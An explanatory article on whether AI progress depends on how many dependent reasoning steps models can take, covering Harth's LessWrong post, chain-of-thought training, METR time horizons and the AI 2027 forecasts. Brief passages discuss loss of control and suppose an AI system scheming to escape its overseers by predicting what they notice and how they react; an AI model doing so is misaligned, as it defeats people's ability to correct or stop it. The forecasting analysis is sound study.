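# Reasoning steps and AI timelines: does progress depend on how long models can reason, and when would that become dangerous?

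## What a reasoning step is and how language models take many of them

Large language models are programs that continue a text. Given a question, they produce an answer piece by piece, and on hard questions the newer ones first write out intermediate results, often at great length. Some people who forecast dangerous AI think the main thing keeping present systems from escaping human control is that they cannot reason for long enough without making mistakes. If these forecasters are right, when AI becomes dangerous depends on how quickly models become able to reason for longer. The debate took its present form in February 2025, when Rafael Harth published *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, and readers who expected faster progress argued with him in the comments.

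A reasoning step, in this debate, is an inference that uses the result of an earlier one. Suppose a month begins on a Thursday and a committee meets on the day after the first Monday. The first Monday is the 5th, so the meeting is on the 6th. Nobody can work out the second date without first working out the first, in the head or on paper. Harth calls this kind of reasoning sequential. D depends on C, C on B and B on A, so a person or a model cannot guess the answer in one go. He thinks that surprisingly few questions require sequential reasoning, but that hard research does, and so does any plan by an AI system to deceive the people in charge of it.

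### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To choose the next token, it runs the whole text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does many simple calculations and feeds its results into the next layer. Each run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs the longer text through the same stack again.

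The model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as making the computation wider but never deeper. Because each layer can build on the one below, one pass can make a few inferences that depend on each other, but not a series that grows with the problem.

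Models can get around this by writing. Suppose a model is given five objects in a row and a long list of rearrangements to apply in order, a concrete version of a problem that He and colleagues use in their experiments. If it has to name the final order at once, it must process the entire list in one pass through the stack. If it writes down the current order after each rearrangement, every new pass starts from a finished result and has only one more rearrangement to apply. The text serves as working memory, like the paper somebody uses for long division. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) also argue, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, that transformers, the network design behind most language models, do a vast amount of work in parallel but little in series unless they write. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial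 Problems* (2024) proves this for particular classes of problem.

A token is not a reasoning step, though. Most tokens in a written argument are connecting words, one inference may take a sentence or a page to write out, and a short inference may need no writing at all. Steps are therefore harder to count than tokens, which matters when someone claims that a model can take a certain number of steps.

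Such written working is called chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps and showed how to get it from a model that does not produce it by default. With eight worked examples placed before the question, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, set a new record on a collection of mathematical word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had received extra training for the purpose. The examples brought out an ability PaLM already had, without changing the model itself.

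Developers then trained models to do this well using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful kind of attempt more probable. A reasoning model is one trained in this way to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), describes one such procedure in detail. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program compared the final answer with the known result, or ran the code against test cases. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for putting the working between the prescribed markers, but not for the quality of the working.

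The procedure then scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right. Ignoring the marks for format, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the model towards the tokens in the right attempts and away from those in the wrong ones. If all sixteen attempts fail, every score is zero, so training doesn't favour any attempt over the others. The method therefore works on questions that the model can already answer correctly some of the time.

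R1-Zero is an experimental version of R1 that DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning alone. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although training did not reward length. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, as the model stopped to re-examine what it had written. When the researchers doubled the permitted length to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and length both jumped. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in a single chain. DeepSeek-AI added further stages of training to produce R1, the more readable model that appears in Harth's post.

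Other developers have done the same. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, giving models more computing power for intermediate steps before the answer has led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

### The seven-card puzzle

Harth illustrates this with a puzzle. Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four consecutive cards each sit between two equal numbers, and the other three each sit between two different numbers. The task is to name seven numbers that fit. Harth doubts that anyone could solve it in a single step, though many people could with a little thought. He chose it partly because it probably resembles nothing in the published literature that a model could copy.

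Suppose the cards are numbered 1 to 7, and cards 2, 3, 4 and 5 are the four with equal neighbours. The obvious first idea, putting only zeros beside those four cards, fails because it makes cards 1 to 6 all zeros. Card 7 sits between cards 6 and 1, so it would also have equal neighbours, whatever its own number. That makes at least five such cards, and the puzzle allows only four.

After this failure, the solver goes back to what the condition requires. Card 2 has equal neighbours, so cards 1 and 3 match. By the same argument, cards 2 and 4 match, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 6. Cards 1, 3 and 5 therefore share one number and cards 2, 4 and 6 share one, but the two numbers can differ. This suggests an alternating pattern, 0-1-0-1-0-1, with card 7 still open. A zero there would put card 6 between two zeros, and a one would put card 1 between two ones. Either choice again gives five cards with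 equal neighbours, so card 7 needs a third number, which gives the answer 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.

| Card | Its number | Its neighbours | Equal or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 and 1 | different |
| 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 | equal |
| 3 | 0 | 1 and 1 | equal |
| 4 | 1 | 0 and 0 | equal |
| 5 | 0 | 1 and 1 | equal |
| 6 | 1 | 0 and 2 | different |
| 7 | 2 | 1 and 0 | different |

Finding the answer took a series of inferences, each depending on the one before, but checking it takes seven independent comparisons, so a mistake in one does not affect the others. A solver who is unreliable at finding answers can still do well on a puzzle like this by checking each attempt and starting again if it is wrong.

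Harth describes how several models answered the puzzle and groups them by their approach. OpenAI's GPT-4, given the puzzle on 17 April 2023, repeated the question and gave a completely wrong answer without any working. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning. Its answer was still wrong in the transcript Harth describes, but he says it occasionally succeeded, which the earlier version never did. The weakness of a plain chain is that one bad step ruins everything after it.

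In Harth's account, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and models from DeepSeek also tested whether the conclusion held after writing a chain, and went back to try again if it did not. R1 solved the puzzle, but another DeepSeek model found the key idea several times in a very long transcript and still submitted a wrong solution. Harth describes o3's method but gives no transcript.

Harth's transcripts illustrate three ways to answer a question well, but they are too thin as evidence to estimate a growth rate. He generally shows the first transcript he got from each model, which protects against cherry-picking but cannot establish a success rate, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. His grouping is also disputable. He puts o1, OpenAI's reasoning model before o3, with the updated GPT-4 as a model that writes a chain without systematic checking, and he concedes that hardly anyone else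 would regard the June 2023 update to GPT-4 as a bigger step than the one from GPT-4 to o1.

### Three meanings of depth

When people in this debate talk about how "deep" or how "long" a model can reason, they may mean the number of dependent steps, the length of the text, or the time a person would need for the same task. These measures can differ widely. The card puzzle takes a person a little thought, but the DeepSeek transcripts were so long that Harth attached them as separate documents.

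The number of steps depends on the method. In a footnote, Harth solves the puzzle mechanically. He writes seven different letters, A to G, turns the condition on the four cards into four equations, and changes one letter for each equation. With the four cards at the start of the row, G becomes B, C becomes A, D becomes B and E becomes A, which gives A-B-A-B-A-F-B, the same solution rotated. Harth counts this as four steps. But only the change to E uses the result of an earlier change (E must equal C, and C has already become A), so the longest chain of dependent steps is two. Trial and error, with its two false starts, takes more steps than either count. There is no agreed unit, so a claim that a model "can do four steps" means little without a stated way of counting them.

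The length of a model's text is a poor measure of how many reasoning steps it took, because a long chain may contain many dependent steps, or a few steps and a lot of checking. Harth took DeepSeek's constant double-checking, even of things it had already got right, as a sign that difficulty climbs steeply with the length of an argument. A reply under the post offered another explanation, that R1's training gave it no reason to be brief. A pupil who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour may sensibly spend the other two checking the answers. The published reward supports this explanation, since it covers correctness and format but includes no penalty for length.

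Human working time is easier to measure than reasoning steps, because researchers can pay people to do the tasks and time them. But it includes everything that takes time, not only reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones. Copying out a thousand addresses takes a day but involves almost no such reasoning. Hours also don't rise in proportion to steps. In the discussion, Harth supposes that people need more than twice the time for twice the steps. If so, a model that gains steps at a constant pace would appear to speed up when its progress is measured in hours. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every measured time and still disagree about how many steps it represents.

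### Time horizon and loss of control

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, publishes the best-known series of these measurements.

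Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses their definition for emergency planning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it. The field has no common, clear definition, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), so a forecast should state which kind of event it covers.

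Harth's argument concerns AI systems that act against people on their own initiative. The dispute about these systems is over how many more dependent steps a model would need to become dangerous, and how fast models are gaining them. In 2025 he guessed that human-level AI was more than ten years away, perhaps fifteen, while some who replied expected it much sooner. The rate of growth matters little if the dangerous level is only a few steps away, but if it is thousands of steps away, models that gain one step at a time will reach it decades later than models that keep doubling.

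## The view that models gain steps slowly

In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Harth argues against an older picture of AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of AI, had argued that the least and most intelligent people have nearly the same brain, so an AI that matched the least intelligent would soon surpass the most intelligent. Harth thinks this was roughly right for one part of thinking but wrong for thinking as a whole.

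### Generating thoughts and assessing them

Thought generation, as Harth calls it, is the part that fits the old picture. It is unconscious and produces the ideas that pop into people's heads. Thought assessment is conscious and deliberate, as when somebody mulls over an idea and gradually realises it is worse than it seemed. According to Harth, the brain has a separate module for each, while language models have only a generator. He thinks models went from subhuman to superhuman at generating thoughts within a few years. Their overall performance improved much less, because strengthening only one of the two parts brings diminishing returns.

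Harth takes the central idea from Sarah Constantin, who compared OpenAI's early model GPT-2 to a person who is tired and not paying attention. He argues that several weaknesses of language models make sense if they work like a clever, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind. GPT-2 got the grammar and mood of a scene right but had trouble with the details. Language models are bad at introspection and especially at sequential reasoning, and they have more trouble with what they said half a minute ago than with what was in their training data. Harth also suspects that most benchmarks, and many IQ test questions, mainly measure thought generation, because people either see the answer at once or never find it, so high scores on such tests do little to change his mind.

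A model without a special assessment module can still imitate one by writing a chain of thought and checking it. Harth accepts that a generator can in principle do any sequential reasoning this way, but he considers it an open question how far this substitute can go. For his forecast, he assumes that it keeps working and asks how much further it has to go.

### From four steps to AGI

Harth's next premise is that both hard research and scheming against people require sequential reasoning. An AI system trying to escape its overseers would have to work out what they would notice, then how they would react, then what to do about the reaction. One commenter objected that a model might soon help people engineer a virus that kills everyone, with humans doing the laboratory work. Harth replied that he treats human misuse separately from the autonomous actions of a misaligned AI, and he agreed that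 misuse could become feasible first. His date therefore does not predict when misuse will become dangerous.

Harth draws a scale of consecutive reasoning steps to show how far models have to go. He puts DeepSeek's model and o3 at 4, and humans at the far end because they can make indefinite progress on a problem given unlimited time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across intellectual work. Harth counts an AI as AGI only if it can outperform what a smart person can figure out in ten years. He thinks models in early 2025 were competing with what such a person can figure out in minutes, and that a great many steps separate the two levels.

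Harth also sees no reason to expect progress to speed up suddenly at some point. Models have only just begun to reason sequentially, and humans do it differently, so he can't infer such a point from the brain. So even if everything goes smoothly, his best guess is that AGI is more than ten years away: "Maybe 15 years, I don't know."

He admits that he "pulled these numbers out of my hat", including the 4. He also warns that the steps are not equally hard, because getting from zero to one already requires a thought generator, which may be more than half of the total difficulty. That possibility weakens his case for a long wait, since it would mean that developers had done most of the work before 2025.

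A commenter doubted that humans belong at the far end, asking whether a person with a board and unlimited time could beat AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that plays go and chess. Harth agreed that this was unclear but thought the example irrelevant, since nothing between learning to walk upright and building a spaceship took that much calculation of moves. A person with unlimited time could also write a better go program. He would allow language models the same freedom, so a model that writes a short program for part of a problem gets full credit for solving it. He gives less weight to scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model to organise its work, because he thinks breaking a task into parts is usually the hardest part.

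If Harth is right about the gap, people and models could complement each other for a long time, with models supplying fast, strong reasoning over one to three steps and people supplying the long arguments and the reliability. He finds it plausible that such teams would outperform either working alone. But he is unsure how this would work in practice, because he spends most of his working time in the middle of problems that give no clear feedback, where models had so far helped him little.

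### One more step every so many months

The post describes how far models still have to go but gives little indication of how fast they will progress. Harth discussed this in the comments, after a reader argued that models' time horizon was doubling every four to six months. He liked measuring progress by time horizon, and had himself suggested comparing models with what a smart person can do in five minutes, then an hour, then a day. But he did not find a doubling over any fixed period plausible. He took DeepSeek's constant rechecking as a sign that difficulty grows exponentially with the length of an argument, so he expected "an ability to reliably do one more step every N months".

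If difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps, models would gain steps slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional step makes a problem 25% more work for a model. Three more steps would then require about twice the work, and thirty-one more would require about a thousand times as much. A developer whose computing power doubles every year would gain about three steps each year, so the number of steps would grow linearly while spending grew exponentially.

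Harth still expected progress to look faster than that when measured by how long the problems take people, because he assumed that doubling the number of steps more than doubles that time. Suppose doubling the steps quadruples the time, a four-step problem takes people ten minutes, and a model gains one step every three months.

| Months from the start | Steps the model can do | Human time for such a problem | Average doubling time since the previous row |
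|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 minutes | – |
| 12 | 8 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| 36 | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 12 months |
| 84 | 32 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 24 months |

In the first year, this model would be hard to distinguish from one whose time horizon doubles every six months. The difference would appear later, as each doubling took longer than the one before. A long series of measurements could therefore count against Harth's claim, if human time does rise in this way.

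The time a person needs might rise more steeply with the number of steps. If each further step added 25% to that time, a model that gained a step every three months would double its time horizon about every nine months, for as long as the gains continued. Harth rules out such steady doubling, but here it would follow from his own rate of one step at a time. To rule it out, he needs long arguments to become exponentially harder for models but not for people. He gave a possible reason for this difference in another comment, where he wrote that when somebody thinks about a problem for a month, wrong steps barely affect the result because people have a reliable way of correcting them. His claim about growth therefore depends on models not acquiring an equally reliable way to correct their own wrong steps.

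The rate of growth also fits poorly with Harth's estimate of about fifteen years to AGI, which is best read as a separate guess. He says he gets it by naively extrapolating the progress of the year before his post, but he doesn't show the calculation. At one step every three months, models would gain only sixty steps in fifteen years. When he imagines a sudden jump, he speaks of going from 4 steps to 1,000. If AGI requires something like 1,000, models would have to gain more than five steps a month to get there in that time. For the estimate to be right, either AGI must take far fewer steps than that, or models must gain them much faster than his phrase suggests.

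### Rechecking, money and the brain

The reader who compared R1 to a pupil with time left over in an exam was challenging Harth's main evidence for exponential difficulty. If R1 rechecks its work only because its training didn't reward brevity, the amount of rechecking doesn't show how hard the argument was. Harth did not answer this objection. The objection doesn't explain why the other DeepSeek model got the card puzzle wrong, but that error appears in only one transcript.

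Other readers were willing to believe that models lacked thought assessment but did not see why supplying it would take a decade. Harth himself writes that AI companies have focused on sequential reasoning and put tremendous effort into it. One commenter expected that once companies had identified the obstacle, progress on it would follow the same curves as every other capability. Harth replied by asking how anyone would estimate the time. The transformer, which made thought generation possible, arrived 61 years after the field of AI began in 1956. If assessment is as hard as generation and AGI needs a dedicated assessor, two assumptions he called non-obvious, then the equivalent idea for assessment would take another 61 years. Harth did not believe this answer, but he thought it equally wrong to count from 2019, when AI first somewhat resembled AGI.

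Harth's reply shows that the starting point is arbitrary, but it gives no reason to expect a long wait. The commenter answered that calendar years are the wrong measure when investment in AI over the next couple of years might match all previous investment in the field. Another reader pointed out that researchers developed the transformer more or less as soon as they had the computing power to make it useful. If so, most of the 61 years were spent waiting for hardware, and a second invention need not take as long. Harth's forecast also assumes that developers keep improving the substitute, while his reply concerns a different route. He grants that a more brain-like AI would change the structure of his argument.

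One reader saw little difference between applying reasoning for 3 steps and applying it for 1,000. The reader argued that developers could compare many attempts at a problem, see which ways of breaking it up led to correct answers more often, and train models to prefer them. Humans must have got the ability from somewhere, the reader added, and the brain was unlikely to have much special architecture for it. Harth called this point about the brain "probably a crux". He thinks the brain has a lot of such architecture, and says he probably wouldn't consider thought assessment so difficult otherwise.

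The same reader found thought generation more impressive. Harth answered that people tend to be more impressed by a mental process the less they can observe it in themselves, which makes them poor judges of difficulty. The old stereotype was that AI would be good at reasoning but bad at creativity, humour and intuition, and language models have turned out closer to the reverse. He suspects that the conscious processes are harder to build.

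Another commenter agreed that this was a crux but took the opposite side, citing Steven Byrnes's neuroscience writing for the view that the cortex is mostly uniform. On this view, the brain has very little special machinery for assessing thoughts, and humans owe their success mainly to scale and skill with tools. Harth also cites Byrnes, for the idea that the brain generates and assesses thoughts by fundamentally different processes. Both readings of Byrnes could be right, since a mostly uniform cortex could work alongside a separate system for assessing thoughts elsewhere in the brain.

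Even if Harth is right about the brain, his conclusion about models doesn't follow directly. Evolution may have needed special machinery for something that training can produce in a general-purpose network, and he says that comparisons with the brain don't help predict where jumps might come. He doesn't defend the two-part model in the post, saying that this would take at least 20,000 words, and he told one critic that rejecting the conclusion on these grounds was "completely fair". He thinks the two-part model deserves some credit for explaining why language models weren't already superhuman, though probably not enough to convince anyone. The credit is small because he already knew about the weaknesses it explains.

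### Harth's ten problems and later comments

Harth had already abandoned a stronger version of his view, that language models would remain bad at sequential reasoning indefinitely. He held it about two years before DeepSeek's reasoning models appeared, when he wrote ten problems to measure progress towards AGI. He keeps the problems private but describes them as logic puzzles. He thinks most smart LessWrong readers would solve all ten with enough time, though he has never tested this.

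For a long time models solved only one of the ten problems, and Harth doubted that o3 would do better. Then DeepSeek's model solved two, and o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, solved three on its high setting. Harth wrote that he was "pretty shocked", less by the number than by which problem DeepSeek's model had solved. He significantly raised his probability that language models can scale to AGI, though not to 50%. He no longer thought sequential reasoning was an insurmountable obstacle and now expected models to solve most of the remaining problems, so he said that scores of five or eight would not change his estimate as much. A perfect score within a year would raise it above 50%, and one within three years probably would too. Nobody else can repeat the test on newer models while the problems stay private.

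Harth has also said that his slower forecast would be less likely if sequential reasoning is a single trick that models have now learnt. If it is, he expected this to become mostly clear in as little as two or three years, which means from early 2027. He is more frightened by the possibility of progress that is quick but not exponential. He wrote that this could still end in disaster even if it took fifteen years, which feels like a short time to him.

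By May 2025, Harth had dismissed one published measure of how well models handle long tasks, probably METR's time horizon, as unreasonable. He said he lacked the energy to argue the point and predicted that the paper was "not going to age well". In another comment that spring, he confirmed that he badly wants language models to matter less than they do, and that he worries a lot about this clouding his judgement. He gave no new date for AGI in any of these comments.

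At least one supporter of Harth's view has since changed position. This commenter had just published a similar argument and fully endorsed Harth's post, but later admitted underestimating how far reasoning models could scale. In 2026, after seeing a score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the commenter conceded a bet on AI progress and now considers very short timelines more likely than not.

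## The view that the number of steps doubles or jumps

The reader who told Harth that time horizons were doubling every four to six months also worked out how long the doubling would have to go on. In mathematics, this commenter put the models of early 2025 at about 30 minutes of human work. The level at which things would get close to "crazy" was perhaps 64 hours, which is seven doublings away:

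30 minutes × 2⁷ = 3,840 minutes = 64 hours

Seven doublings take 3.5 years at six months each and 2.3 years at four months each. Harth had estimated about fifteen years by extrapolating from what he saw as the same recent progress.

### Why the starting point hardly matters

Another reader thought the commenter's starting figures were too high, at least for programming, where the commenter had suggested an hour. This reader couldn't get an hour's worth of work out of any model and guessed 15 minutes, or five to ten for debugging. The commenter thought 15 minutes was also plausible. But if the horizon doubles steadily, halving the starting point adds only one doubling, or four to six months. Raising the endpoint from 64 hours to about 1,000 adds four doublings, or 16 months to two years.

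The lack of an agreed unit therefore matters little to the steady-doubling forecast, which depends mostly on whether the doubling continues. If models instead gain one step at a time, a target sixteen times as far away takes about sixteen times as long to reach, so Harth's forecast depends heavily on numbers he admits he made up.

However, the commenter's own median for AGI "in a strong sense" was about seven years, three times the 2.3 years that the faster doubling gives. The only explanation in the comments is that they expected it to take longer in practice. Part of the difference must come from the two estimates having different endpoints, since 64 hours marks the approach of dramatic change, not AGI itself.

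There are independent reasons for a discount. The horizon can vary by many orders of magnitude with the type of task, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, and it depends strongly on the success rate required. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) reports from METR's data that raising that rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to about a fifth. Making up a fivefold cut takes a little over two doublings, so the stricter standard adds roughly a year. Most of the commenter's extra 4.7 years would have to come from elsewhere, such as the gap between test tasks and real jobs.

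The commenter also said what would change their mind. The test uses software tasks that take a median of eight hours for quite good engineers, perhaps the top 40% at the trading firm Jane Street, who start with little knowledge of the particular task. Within that constraint, the tasks should resemble real software jobs as closely as possible. Models can use huge amounts of computing power and work very differently from people. The commenter expected them to succeed at 70% of such tasks within three to five years, or between February 2028 and February 2030.

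If models failed the test, the commenter would triple the time the trend then implied for reaching 64 hours. Suppose models had reached only two hours and each doubling was taking a year. The remaining five doublings would take five years, so the commenter's new median would be fifteen years away, much like Harth's in 2025. A pass would be less informative, because a sudden jump in reasoning ability would also produce one.

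### A single skill

Harth's post raises the possibility that sequential reasoning is a single trick and that models will go from 4 steps to 1,000 in two more years. That is about eight doublings, or one every three months, which is only slightly faster than the four-month doubling that other readers assumed. It looks like a jump mainly because Harth counts steps and they counted hours. If doubling the steps quadruples the time people need for a task, the same progress would double the time horizon every six weeks.

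The reader who saw little difference between reasoning for 3 steps and for 1,000 thought it natural to expect the number of steps to double or jump. A long argument requires organising the steps and checking along the way that they still make sense, to avoid a lot of useless work. On this view, the same skill is needed at the tenth step and the nine-hundredth, and developers can train it. The reader added that models could already generate more thoughts than they could use, so any progress in assessing thoughts should bring especially steep gains. This follows from Harth's own two-part model. If strengthening only the generator brings diminishing returns, strengthening the neglected assessor should bring large ones.

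Suppose a model gets one step in ten wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and sends the model back to try again. About one accepted step in 90 is now wrong. If the checker improves until it catches 99%, about one in 900 is wrong. The model can then take about ten times as many steps between mistakes, even though it is no better at producing them.

This depends on the checker noticing the generator's mistakes. A model that checks its own work may accept a wrong step for the same reason it wrote it. It also doesn't always recognise a right step. For example, a DeepSeek model found the key to Harth's card puzzle but still gave the wrong answer.

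Training is another obstacle to a jump. A model trained with the method behind R1 learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails, so developers can't start with arguments of 1,000 steps. They don't need to if the skill carries over from short arguments to long ones. Otherwise, they have to train at one length until models sometimes succeed at the next, and the number of steps would rise gradually instead of jumping. Harth and the reader disagreed about which is more likely, but Harth accepted that the question might be mostly settled in two or three years, between February 2027 and February 2028.

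### Fewer new skills for each doubling

A third group expects doublings to come faster and faster. AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, and *Timelines Forecast* supplies the calculations for its early stages. In the forecast, Eli Lifland gave a 45% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, and Nikola Jurkovic gave 40%. Both thought steady doubling at least as likely and gave 10% to doublings that slow down. These figures leave out any speed-up from AI systems doing AI research, which the forecast adds separately.

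Lifland and colleagues argue that, for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. They admit that this may not hold for AI systems, which have so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

One of the scenario's authors explained the idea further in a forum discussion of METR's measurements. If a model can only do tasks up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that matters only in longer ones. People have a limited number of skills that models lack, and most of these already matter in fairly short tasks. Working alone for an hour takes many skills that a six-minute task doesn't, but going from one day to ten days takes few new ones. If models pick up skills at a constant pace, each doubling of task length should take less time than the last. The single-skill view is the extreme case, with almost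 nothing left to learn after the first few steps.

In the original forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the time for n doublings is

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The term 0.9ⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so even unlimited doublings take no more than 10T months. The difference from steady doubling is small at first but later becomes enormous. Here both curves start from the commenter's 30 minutes, with a first doubling time of four months and a working year of 2,000 hours.

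| Human time for the task | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | 7 | 28 months | 21 months |
| 4 working years | 14 | 56 months | 31 months |
| 520 working years | 21 | 84 months | 36 months |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | never | 40 months |

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal objected that the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and how quickly later doublings get shorter, not on the starting horizon. A Reddit user who changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds found that the most common arrival date for superhuman programming was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

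Lifland replies that nobody should expect the faster curve at such short horizons. In his revised version, growth starts out faster than exponential in only a quarter of the simulations, and a switch to faster growth becomes more likely as the horizon gets longer. This answers the objection about nanosecond horizons, but the 10% cut in each successive doubling time is still a guess. It implies that going from a one-month horizon to two months takes about 60% as long as going from one day to two, and titotal found no measurement to support any such figure.

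Extending the length of tasks that models can do might even get harder as the tasks get longer. titotal suggests that an amateur can get through a week's programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but that a year's project needs somebody with years of experience. Examples of long projects are also scarcer than examples of short ones, and models learn from vast amounts of data. A participant in the forum discussion added that longer tasks require a model to keep track of more text, and that with the usual design, ten times the text can require a hundred times the computing power. Another replied that people manage ten-year projects without ten times the memory, so there must be a way to avoid this problem, though it may take a new design.

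METR's data isn't enough to determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the eleven measurements then available, and they fit almost equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The trend has been steeper since 2024, but in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, was inclined not to treat this as confirmation of faster-than-exponential growth. He noted that other benchmarks, which nobody expects to follow such a curve, also sped up. Companies also began to spend far more on reinforcement learning in 2024, and he doubted they could keep increasing that spending at the same pace.

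### Whether the horizon has to become infinite

AI 2027 also makes an argument that doesn't depend on data. It says that some AI system will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend "should eventually shoot to infinity", which a steady doubling can't do. It concedes that this depends on what a time horizon means.

If the horizon is the task length up to which an AI system does at least as well as people, it becomes infinite once the system matches people at every length. This can happen without the system improving any faster. One participant in the forum discussion compared the horizon to the time per move a grandmaster would need to beat the best chess computer. That time would have risen steadily and then become infinite shortly after IBM's Deep Blue, though the computers' play did not suddenly improve.

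METR's definition of the time horizon is based on whether the model succeeds, not whether it beats people, so a finite horizon may be enough for a model to count as superhuman. Another participant cited Fermat's Last Theorem, which took Andrew Wiles about seven years to prove after many highly skilled people had failed. People can't reliably prove something that hard in seven years, so an AI system that couldn't do it either would not be behind them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that a software engineer does at most ten years of actual engineering in a career, so 80% success on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman.

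The choice of definition can change the result absurdly. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, judges models by the range of task lengths over which they beat METR's human participants. The figure in the title, about 845,000 years, comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the short tasks actually used, so it is better evidence about the measure than about Claude.

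The argument shows at most that one kind of horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, which could happen long after AI has become dangerous. Yet assuming faster growth can greatly affect a forecast. If Kokotajlo replaced his faster curve with an exponential one and left his other estimates unchanged, his date for fully automated coding would be five years later.

### What would tell these views apart

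If the doubling time is constant, the seventh doubling takes as long as the first. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, as in AI 2027, the seventh takes just over half as long as the first, and if Harth is right, it takes longer. Two or three doublings are too few to tell which is right. On the faster curve, a first doubling of four months would be followed by doublings of 3.6 and 3.2 months, and measurement error could easily hide such a difference. A lasting return to slower doublings would count against the faster curve, unless growth in spending on AI slowed at the same time. Kokotajlo himself thought in December 2025 that some slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not.

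On the single-skill view, if models acquire a general ability to organise and check their reasoning, their success on long problems should rise sharply, while their success on short ones, already high, should improve only a little. A given model's accuracy should then fall less steeply as tasks get longer, even on kinds of problem that developers never used in training. Steady doubling doesn't require this change, because a model could handle tasks twice as long as its predecessor could and still lose accuracy just as steeply each time the length doubles again. If that is still the pattern in February 2028, the change expected on the single-skill view will not have happened by the deadline that Harth and his reader discussed.

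Measurements of time horizons may end too soon to show whether horizons are still doubling steadily or have started to grow much faster. Longer tasks cost METR more to build and to time with human participants, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027.

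## The view that longer reasoning is not what is missing

Some sceptics think a model could chain together thousands of reasoning steps and still be unable to do original research, because research needs a different kind of step. Harth and the readers who expected faster progress disagreed about how quickly models gain steps, but they mostly treated the steps as alike, which these sceptics think is the mistake. Harth takes the sceptics' view seriously in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, in a section whose idea he credits to Steven Byrnes.

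### Steps that are hard to check

Harth distinguishes three types of sequential reasoning, each contained in the one before.

| Type | What it covers | Harth's examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Any sequential reasoning | Working out which cards in the seven-card puzzle must match; calculating that a chess move is bad |
| B | Sequential reasoning that nobody can easily verify | Retreating a bishop, without help from a chess program, to a square from which it can defend after castling; deciding to work on problems that others are shockingly neglecting |
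| C | Forming a new concept that makes a problem easier to think about | Grouping many different molecules together as "dietary fibre" |

Since type A includes everything, the dispute is over whether progress on its easily checked part carries over to B and C. In early 2025, Harth thought models could do a little of A, but were arguably worse at B and worse still at C. They could play some chess, which takes judgements nobody can easily verify, but they had a vast number of games to learn from. In his card puzzle, they labelled the cards according to whether their neighbours matched. Those labels might count as a new concept, except that models have seen people label things millions of times. He put mathematics problems, and essentially all benchmarks, in the easiest category, so scores could rise a long way without any progress on the other two.

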